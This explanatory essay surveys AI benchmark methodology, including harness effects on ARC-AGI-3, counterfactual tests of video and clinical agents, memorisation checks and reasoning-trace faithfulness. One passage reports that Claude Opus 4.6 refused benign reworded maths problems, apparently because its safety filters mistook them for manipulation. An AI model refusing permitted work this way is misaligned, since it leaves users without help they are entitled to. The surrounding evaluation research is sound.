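ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

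The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model keeps the notes it writes from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize published scores for all twelve combinations, so readers can compare harnesses at the same effort.

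| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the harness raises the score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort. Raising the effort from none to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. The interaction is negative because each change produces much of the gain that the other would have produced. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 96.7% has little left to gain. These games therefore can't show whether effort would matter in the Provider Adapter on harder games.

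Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so both the model and the harness had changed. The outlet admits its own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the gap come from the harness, its interaction with the model and the change of effort, and no one can separate these effects without a score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same games.

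The closest available evidence is a July 2026 experiment that OpenAI describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games in two setups. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. We can't simply use the 25-point gain to fill the missing cell, because the 7.8% and the 99.9% come from a different set of games.

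The change of settings is still a real intervention, and it corrected the impression that GPT-5.6 Sol was just poor at solving puzzles. A few months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Following that example, OpenAI read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress, as a poor puzzle-solver would. OpenAI then noticed that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. Replays can suggest either explanation, and only the change of settings showed how much of the failure was due to lost memory.

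OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. It published only the combined effect of the two settings, so the 25 points can't be divided between them. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. ARC Prize now reports separate scores for the Standard harness, which compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

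A harness can also help on some items and be useless on others. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An evaluator who tested only the familiar game would have greatly overestimated how much the harness helps in general.

None of this explains why Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by so much in the same harness. The models' training data, size or training methods could each contribute to the gap. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually precise notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves had to follow. That could matter a great deal in a harness where notes serve as the model's memory. To test this, someone could make Astra write its notes in ordinary sentences and see how far its score drops.

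### When every score is low

When all systems do badly, the scores alone can't show why. The poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge could come from the task itself, but Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that they could also come from too little data, too little variety among the models or an incomplete survey.

Suppose the best model in such a contest scores 0.25, which means that it accounts for a quarter of the variation in school grades. At least three situations would produce that number:

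- The recorded facts account for 25% of the variation, unrecorded facts for 45% and chance for 30%. A survey with the right extra questions could raise the best score to 0.70.
- The recorded facts account for 25% and chance for the other 75%. No survey would help.
- The recorded facts could account for 50%, but there are too few families for any model to learn how. More families would raise the score, even with the same questions.

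Another 160 models of the same kinds, trained on the same survey, would probably score about 0.25 in all three situations. Those results would make researchers more certain of the score but wouldn't show what limits it. Researchers have to change the survey, the number of families or the type of model to find that out. The later interviews with families pointed to missing causes, but researchers would have to make new predictions using those causes to learn how much the score would rise.

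When the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, they were all tested the same way, so a fault in the harness could similarly have lowered every score. Later results show that there was more than one way to raise the scores. A change of settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, and a newer model reached 62.7% in the Standard harness.

### Drawing the possible causes

A causal diagram shows which of these explanations someone has in mind. Each factor is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) describes three structures that can produce a relationship between a factor X and a result Y.

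| Structure | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Z → X and Z → Y | A later release date (Z) raises both coding scores (X) and translation scores (Y) |
| Mediation | X → M → Y, and also X → Y | A problem (X) affects the answer (Y) directly and through its wording (M) |
| Spurious correlation | X and Y go together because of some unknown common cause | A word in film reviews (X) goes with the label "positive" (Y) because of how someone collected the reviews |

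Leeb and colleagues use "confounding" when the common cause is known and an evaluator can control for it, for instance by comparing only models from the same year. They use "spurious correlation" when the common cause is unknown or too complicated to include.

Holding a mediator fixed can be a mistake. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much Astra benefits from more reasoning effort in the Standard harness, and part of the benefit comes from better notes. If the evaluator gives Astra identical notes at every effort level, the comparison leaves out that part and measures only the direct effect of effort. A user who turns up the effort gets the total effect.

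Leeb and colleagues' most useful case concerns multiplication. Razeghi and colleagues had found that language models answer questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" more accurately when the numbers occur often in the training data. An evaluator who picked numbers at random and never looked at the training data would find that some numbers regularly go with wrong answers, and might conclude that numbers have a property called difficulty, which lowers accuracy. This "difficulty" would even predict results on new questions with the same numbers, but the rules of arithmetic are the same for all of them. It is a dormitive virtue, and the diagram exposes it because the evaluator has to draw an arrow from "difficulty" to accuracy and say what "difficulty" stands for.

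Razeghi and colleagues claimed only that models' accuracy correlates with frequency in the training data. Frequency might make models more accurate, or some other factor might be associated with both. Either explanation fits the results. A developer could decide between them by training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers appear.

Researchers may hesitate to publish a diagram because it gives reviewers more assumptions to attack. Leeb and colleagues reply that a diagram doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and that researchers can revise it as results come in. Their reply is persuasive as long as nobody treats a plausible diagram as a finding. The data often fit several diagrams, and drawing them is useful because it shows researchers which factor to change next.

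### Changing one stage at a time

In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) intervened on AI agents that answer questions about long videos. Such an agent finds the relevant moment (grounding), extracts information from the frames (watching) and works out an answer (reasoning). Existing benchmarks test these stages on different videos, so a weak result on one benchmark doesn't show which stage caused a wrong answer on another.

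Gong and colleagues used 2,522 questions about 227 videos in which people had marked the moments that contain the evidence. The median video lasts 26 minutes, and the median piece of evidence lasts ten seconds. The researchers replaced the moment an agent had chosen with another one, kept the later stages the same, and recorded whether the answer was right. This and similar changes took 60,008 runs across three agents.

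| What the agent saw | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct moment | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| The moment it chose itself | 34.1% | 35.9% | (no separate grounding stage) |
| The whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| A random moment of the same length | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

Replacing a random moment of the video with the correct one raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points. The agents' own choices captured only about a quarter of that gain. When Gong and colleagues removed or replaced half the frames within the correct moment, accuracy changed by at most about five points. Inserting frames from elsewhere in the video reduced accuracy more than leaving frames out. An agent could look at a stretch eight times longer than the evidence with almost no loss of accuracy, which helps explain why benchmarks that reward exact start and end times poorly predict whether final answers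 are correct.

They then asked whether ordinary benchmark scores could have revealed any of this. They defined an agent's causal sensitivity as its accuracy with the correct moment minus its accuracy with a random one. Across nine combinations of agent and number of frames, none of five benchmark scores detectably predicted it. When an agent had found more of the evidence for a question, it was more likely to answer correctly, but grounding was no more likely to decide the outcome.

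The comparison of agents is weak evidence, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. Nine combinations of three agents leave wide margins of error, and the sensitivities of the three agents in the main experiment lie between 16.6 and 17.9 points, so a benchmark had little variation to predict. The analysis of 2,522 questions per agent is stronger evidence. Still, the sensitivity of one question is the difference between two answers that are each right or wrong, which makes it noisy and hard to predict.

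The study also shows that a scorer can fail while the system it scores improves, so someone who saw only the score would wrongly blame the system. One automatic measure of hallucination clearly separated the agents on the videos it was built for. On the new videos it was close to 100% for every agent, and it barely moved when giving the agents the correct moment raised accuracy by 17 points. Gong and colleagues suspect that the agents' long answers contained so many claims that the measure nearly always flagged at least one as unconfirmed.

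### Changing the patient's record

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) changed facts about cancer patients and asked six models to recommend treatments based on the records of 224 cases. One measure, the Consensus Match Score, is high when a model's recommendations cover those of a panel of oncologists. But a model can score well by always proposing the usual treatment for a type of cancer, even if it makes little use of the individual patient's details.

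Turk's Causal Sensitivity Score measures whether a model's recommendations change as they should when the patient's record changes. For example, he changed a tumour's status from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, after which a model should stop recommending drugs that target HER2. In other cases he added a failed treatment, removed test results or altered the history of surgery. Before testing any model, he wrote down how each recommendation ought to change. A language model then gave 1 for the right change, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none.

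| Model | Causal Sensitivity Score (rank) | Consensus Match Score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.473 (1) | 0.480 (6) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.439 (2) | 0.548 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.432 (3) | 0.595 (2) |
| GPT-5 | 0.427 (4) | 0.610 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.394 (5) | 0.575 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.309 (6) | 0.575 (4) |

Turk describes the two rankings as nearly opposite. Their rank correlation is −0.49, but with six models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong 36% of the time. The safer conclusion is that the Consensus Match Score could not replace changing the record, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same consensus score to three decimals but differed by 0.085 in sensitivity.

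All six models scored very low, between 0.039 and 0.172, when the history of surgery changed. Treatment depends on whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour, so these scores could reflect a serious shared weakness, but they could also reflect flaws in the altered cases. Three medical professionals checked 100 of these cases and flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 that involved surgery. Turk's program could delete an operation from one part of a record while other parts still implied that it had taken place. A model could reasonably treat the gap as a clerical error and keep its recommendation, for which it would score 0.

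The edit fails as an intervention in Woodward's sense because it was supposed to change one fact about the patient but also made the record contradict itself. Turk reports that the results are still poor when he keeps only the coherent cases. But that leaves just 20 of the checked surgery cases, so it is hard to say how large the weakness is.

Changing the scorer also changed the scores. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the answers, the five models it hadn't previously judged scored four to seven points lower for the same answers, but the ranking didn't change.

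To find out why models ignored the surgery history, Turk also let them look up sections of the record with a tool instead of reading it all at once. Five models improved, by 2.5 to 20.3 points, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050 even though it looked up the same sections as the others. This suggests its problem was using the information rather than finding it. The experiment also changed the instructions and the layout of the record, and Turk accepts that it doesn't prove this explanation.

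### Looking inside the model

All these experiments change a system's inputs and observe its outputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should also study the internal processes that connect the two. Two models can give the same answers through different processes, one sound and one that fails when conditions change. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help evaluators repair known failures, detect faulty processes behind correct answers and anticipate failures that no test has yet produced.

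Intervening on a model's intermediate steps has sometimes helped explain its results. In one study of knee X-rays, a model first estimated medical features that experts had chosen, then used them to assess arthritis. When experts corrected the estimates, the model's assessments improved significantly, which shows that the assessments depended on those estimates.

Lee and colleagues set three conditions for counting an interpretation as an evaluation:

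- It must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong.
- It must be reproducible, which means that researchers find the same mechanism again in repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs.
- It must be predictive, so that it leads to correct expectations about cases nobody has examined.

In one example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron, one of the model's small computing units, that causes the masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. Both readings fit the training texts, where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and switching the neuron off would remove the masculine word either way. Researchers can tell which reading is right only by using sentences for which the two predict different results, such as one about a male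 nurse. Access to the inside of a model therefore doesn't remove the problem of rival explanations.

Lee and colleagues rate four common kinds of method against their conditions.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which work through features chosen by experts, as with the knee X-rays | Yes | Maybe | No |
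| Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each word | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small program to read a property from a model's internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three conditions. These judgements come from a position paper rather than a common test, but concrete failures support them. For example, researchers who applied a sparse autoencoder to chat conversations found a feature that seemed to control refusals, but it failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

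In textual inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Researchers found that models could often predict the right label from one sentence alone, so a high score could come from this shortcut. But Srikanth and Rudinger later showed that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily rely on it. Evaluators can discover a shortcut by studying the data, but they have to experiment on a particular model to find out whether it uses that shortcut.

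A mechanism inside the model also explains only what the model does with its input. Researchers who traced every step by which GPT-5.6 Sol chose a move in ARC-AGI-3 could learn how it processed the text it received. They would have to examine the harness to learn that the model's earlier reasoning was missing from that text.

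## Can a score show that a system reasons?

People who say an AI system reasons may mean different things. Suppose a language model answers 203 when asked for 7 × 29. One person may mean only that the model gets such problems right. Another may mean that it works through steps that suit the problem, such as multiplying 7 by 9, carrying the 6 and adding it to 7 × 2. A third may mean that it does this as people do, using the same concepts and making the same kinds of mistakes.

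A score counts right answers, so it is direct evidence only that the model gets such problems right. Claims about explanation and reasoning concern the process behind the answers, and different processes can produce the same answer.

### Recall, association and search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in its answer, through a chain of intermediate concepts. They write a simple search as a series of steps:

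$$s_1 = f_1(x),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\ \dots,\quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, and $f_t$ is the operation the system chooses for that step. The search ends at the first state that meets the goal. The result of each step affects which operation comes next and whether to stop, so running the same five steps on every problem would not count as search.

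They contrast this with memorisation, which reproduces text from the training data almost word for word and usually fails if the wording changes much. One question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could work out the name "appeal to ignorance" without having met it before.

What they call comprehension falls between the two and relies on learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". A system can pick the right option just by associating "people" with "populated".

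The process a model needs to answer a question depends on what the model has seen. A model that has seen only three school mathematics questions of a certain style may need a search to answer the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only a familiar pattern. Nwadike and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot show which process the model used, because the right answer is the same in both cases.

The argument works well for short questions in a familiar style, but accuracy can reveal more than it suggests. Most language models are transformers, which produce one token per pass. Theoretical results suggest that a single pass can't handle computations whose number of steps has to grow with the length of the problem. If so, a system that keeps solving new problems of this kind as they get longer must be taking intermediate steps somewhere, unless the problems have a shortcut. Its accuracy would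 then be evidence of a multi-step process, although it wouldn't show what the steps were.

It's also hard to tell from a benchmark's name which process it tests. Nwadike and colleagues list ReClor, a benchmark of logical arguments, among those that require search, but they also take an example of comprehension from it.

### Two ways to score 80

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with five options each. One system solves 80 by a suitable procedure and gets the other 20 wrong. Another has memorised 75 answers and guesses the remaining 25, getting five of them right on average, so it also scores 80 on average.

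A tester now alters every item so that the memorised answers no longer help. The system that uses the procedure still scores 80, while the one that relied on memory has to guess all 100 and scores about 20. The table adds two less clear-cut cases.

| System | Original items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 80 by a procedure | 80 | 80 |
| Recalls 75 and guesses 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Solves 50, recalls 25 and guesses 25 | 80 | 60 |
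| Solves 80 by a procedure, but misreads a quarter of the altered items and gets them wrong | 80 | 60 |

The test separates the top two rows but not the bottom two. A drop from 80 to 60 could mean that the system had memorised some of the answers, or that it had trouble reading the new wording.

A score that doesn't drop when test items are altered is also ambiguous. The system may be searching step by step, or it may be using associations general enough to cover the altered items. If the tester changes only the numbers, for example, the system could fill them into a memorised template. Even if the system does follow a procedure, the score doesn't show whether people would use the same one.

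Testers can learn more by using both edits that change a question's meaning and paraphrases that preserve it, much as Harding and Sharadin proposed for addition. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this design to separate reasoning from recall. A system that recalls answers may repeat its old answer after the edit but fail to give it after the paraphrase. In the example, if the old answers remain among the options and the second system still picks them, it gets all 75 memorised items wrong and scores about 5. A score so far below the 20 expected from guessing would be much better evidence of recall than an ordinary drop.

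### What GPQA was built for

Developers can easily turn a score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, into a claim about reasoning. Reuel explains in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the benchmark consists of 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. It was designed for studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. For that purpose, the questions need to be hard for non-experts, but the difficulty can lie in either knowledge or reasoning. Yet when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it presented the model's 87% on GPQA as a result for "graduate level reasoning", and other developers use the benchmark in the same way.

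In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine how well GPQA scores support narrower and broader claims, using only the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

The narrowest claim is that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences. This claim depends mainly on whether the questions cover the subjects and whether the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is good evidence that the questions test specialised knowledge, although some topics may be missing. Nobody had compared the results with other multiple-choice science tests.

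A broader claim is that the system can answer scientific questions in general. Salaudeen and colleagues want this claim supported by evidence that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in real graduate exams, but they found no such evidence.

The claim that the system has general reasoning ability requires the most evidence. The questions would have to cover the different parts of reasoning, and the scores would have to agree with scores on other reasoning tests and differ from scores on tests of knowledge alone. Salaudeen and colleagues find the coverage unclear and the agreement unverified. They also can't tell whether GPQA measures scientific reasoning or specialised knowledge and memorisation. GPQA's creators compared the experts with people who could use Google, but a model might still use what it absorbed in training to answer a question that a person can't look up in limited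 time.

This is a judgement about missing evidence, and it doesn't show that models answer GPQA questions without reasoning. Later studies could supply some of that evidence, but Desai and colleagues had difficulty separating reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks, which is not encouraging. Salaudeen and colleagues also point out that AI research has not yet clearly established how reasoning, other abilities and test results relate to one another. In her talk, Reuel calls the jump from a GPQA score to graduate-level reasoning "way too broad", but Salaudeen and colleagues still regard GPQA as useful for the narrower claims.

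### What happens when researchers alter the items?

Early studies of altered items found many shortcuts. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a common-sense test proposed in 2011. In one item, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed. In another version, the owner has to get "it" repaired. The model has to decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Because people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, a model can choose correctly without understanding the accident.

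In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned such sentences into nonsense that people wouldn't be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa, a language model that had in some cases scored above 80% on the benchmark, still got at least 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is clearer evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy would be, because the altered sentences no longer contained the information needed for a proper answer.

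Other studies kept the problems solvable. In one, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. It did better than chance on such sums but much worse than in base ten. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter-sequence puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, Mitchell reports that people did about as well with the scrambled alphabet as with the ordinary one, while the models did substantially worse.

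GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, by replacing its fixed questions with many controlled variants. One question concerns a 60-foot dolphin with 16 one-foot remoras attached, a quarter of which leave. The remaining 12 have a combined length of 12 feet, or 20% of the dolphin's length. If the dolphin were 40 feet long, the answer would be 30%, so a model that had memorised "20%" would get it wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that models were less accurate when a question included irrelevant numbers.

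Changing a problem's numbers creates a new ambiguity, because a model may understand the problem but make an arithmetic mistake. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, therefore kept the mathematics the same and changed only the text. They altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, writing the text up and down the columns of a grid, or alternating the letters of two problems. If decoding the text required a rule, they gave it to the model.

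GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, so current models can do far better on altered problems than the older results suggest. These results are strong evidence that the models had not merely memorised the text of the problems. But the alterations leave the answers unchanged, so the models could still have decoded a problem and then remembered its answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to work on the altered text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters mistook the strange text for an attempt to manipulate the model. If so, the low score reflects a tendency to refuse, and it is unclear how well the model would have solved the problems.

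Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. They attempted the problems, but Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong. Decoding the text also adds work before the mathematics begins. Some open models fell to 0% when words in the text were broken into single letters, which could be a failure to read the problem rather than to do the mathematics.

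In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one request and scored only the last. All five open models were less accurate on that problem when others came before it. The researchers attribute the drop to interference from the models' own earlier reasoning.

Current models are not robust to every kind of change. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard errors in the questions lowered GPT-5.4 Thinking's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, the largest such drop among the frontier configurations. On clean text, the model was almost exactly as accurate as in its standard mode. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption. The result doesn't contradict the 3% loss in Golikov and colleagues' study, because that study used only reversible changes, whereas a typing error can destroy information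 that a solver needs.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The researchers used puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty and check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

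Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write long reasoning with similar ones that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were still well below their output limit. The researchers saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

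Part of the collapse would occur even if a model always followed the right procedure but sometimes made a mistake in a move. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks about 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only about 8% of the time. Its chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks is about 3 in 100,000.

Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. This would be expected if they already knew the procedure but failed to carry it out correctly, though Shojaee and colleagues found it surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which fits less well with a constant error rate.

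Critics, including Lawsen and colleagues, objected that the models might have run out of room for their answers. The limit was 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. That leaves about 16 tokens per move for twelve disks, which is tight, but about 250 per move for eight disks. Two follow-up studies make it unlikely that length explains the failures at eight disks:

- *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit.
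- Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks.

Shorter answers don't stop slips from adding up, however, because one wrong move in any of them still spoils the whole solution.

The results for another puzzle, River Crossing, had a simpler explanation. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, but a boat that size can't get more than five pairs across under these rules, so they had marked models wrong on puzzles that have no solution. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat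 boat.

The faulty items don't account for every failure in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution.

Scores fell to near zero on both puzzles, for partly different reasons. The zeros for six or more pairs in River Crossing are not evidence about reasoning. The failures in the Tower of Hanoi are evidence that these models couldn't reliably carry out long procedures, which is a narrower conclusion than that their reasoning was an illusion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the point at which they failed is a poor guide to where current models would fail.

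### Can written reasoning fill the gap?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace seems to provide evidence of how a model reached its answer that a score leaves out, but Nwadike and colleagues say it must pass two separate tests: its steps must be correct (validity), and it must reflect what the model actually relied on for its answer (faithfulness).

They propose two measures of validity. Suppose a model solves $N$ problems, and its solution to problem $j$ has $n_j$ steps, of which $c_j$ are correct:

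$$\text{SVR} = \frac{c_1/n_1 + c_2/n_2 + \dots + c_N/n_N}{N} \qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{\text{number of solutions with } c_j = n_j}{N}$$

The step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of correct steps per solution, while the verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If a model solves two problems in four steps each and makes one mistake in the second, its SVR is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 87.5%, but its VSR is 50%.

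Checking a model's steps can reveal problems that don't show up in an accuracy score. Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked how older models, including GPT-4, multiplied multi-digit numbers. Ananya reports that the intermediate steps could be completely wrong even when the final answer was right.

Mitchell's group asked people and three reasoning models to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and state the rule behind each one. ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles that each test a simple concept such as "inside" or "horizontal". When the models had the right answer, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, which have no meaning in the puzzle. The stated rules are evidence about whether models reason as people do, which accuracy alone could not test. But an unintended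 rule is not always a sign of bad reasoning, because it can also fit all the examples.

Mitchell argues that the stated rules were faithful because they almost always matched the models' answers, including the wrong ones. This match makes the rules more credible, but a model could also produce an answer first and then state a rule that fits it.

A better test of faithfulness is to change a step and check whether the answer changes. If a trace contains 7 × 9 = 63 and a tester changes the 63 to 64, a model that relies on the trace should answer 204 instead of 203. If it still answers 203, it may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the error. The tester would have to read the steps that follow to tell which.

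Results from such tests are mixed. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that answers could stay the same after substantial changes to the trace. In 2025, Chen and colleagues raised similar doubts about newer reasoning models. Zaman and Srivastava replied later that year that many tests are too strict, because they require a trace to mention every influence on the answer. A hint in the question can affect the answer through the trace even if the trace never mentions the hint.

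Studies from 2026 also give mixed evidence on whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports that models sometimes solved mathematics problems with no reasoning trace, so the trace is not always necessary. Von Recum and colleagues, whose work Golikov and colleagues cite, inserted errors into traces and found that the errors could derail a model. This weakness is also evidence that the answer depended on the trace.

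*Brittlebench* (2026) found that altered prompts lowered the quality of reasoning traces, as rated by GPT-5 Thinking, and that trace quality was linked to accuracy. Poor reasoning may have caused the wrong answers, but a confusing prompt could also have harmed the traces and the answers separately.

Nwadike and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is something to measure and improve, and that imperfect traces are still worth using. This is reasonable as long as evaluators report the results of faithfulness tests along with the traces. Outsiders can't always run these tests, because some developers don't release the full traces. This is partly why Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude and DeepSeek models for most of their experiments.

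### Is reliable success enough?

One can also argue that evidence about a system's process is not needed to show that it reasons. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes tests such as the Winograd challenge as a "highly functionalist approach" to reasoning, which identifies reasoning by what a system can do. On this view, a system reasons if it reliably solves varied and new problems.

There is a good case that a score can show that a system reasons. We judge whether other people can reason by how they handle new problems, without examining their brains. Requiring a particular process could also exclude systems that use unfamiliar but sound methods. If two processes gave the same results on every possible problem, a user would have no practical reason to care which one a system used.

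The case of Clever Hans, which Mitchell retells, supports this view up to a point. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop. Pfungst discovered this by changing the test conditions, without examining what happened inside the horse. But he first had to suspect that Hans was using a method other than arithmetic, and more questions of the usual kind would only have added to the horse's record of success.

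AI evaluators face the same difficulty. They also often don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure that a problem is new to it. Still, the functionalist view is convincing for someone who only wants to know whether a system will solve new problems. Success is also evidence of how the system solves them, and it becomes stronger evidence as tests rule out other methods, but it can't show that the system reasons as people do.

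Even on the functionalist view, one average is not enough to show that a system reasons, because the system has to succeed reliably across different problems. For instance, averaging Claude Opus 4.6's results on the two ARC-AGI-3 games would hide its complete failure on the unfamiliar one.

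## What can one score support in a safety evaluation?

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system wants to know whether it could cause serious harm, and may not care whether it reasons as people do. They may have any of four claims in mind. The table illustrates these with a system that a developer has tested on breaking into computer networks.

| Claim | Example | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
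| Ability | "It can break into a protected network." | One verified success |
| Inability | "It can't break into a protected network." | Failure even when testers have drawn out its best performance |
| Propensity | "It tends to break into networks without being asked." | How often it does so when nothing forces it to, in situations like those of actual use |
| Uplift | "It helps unskilled people break into networks." | What people achieve with it, compared with what they achieve without it |

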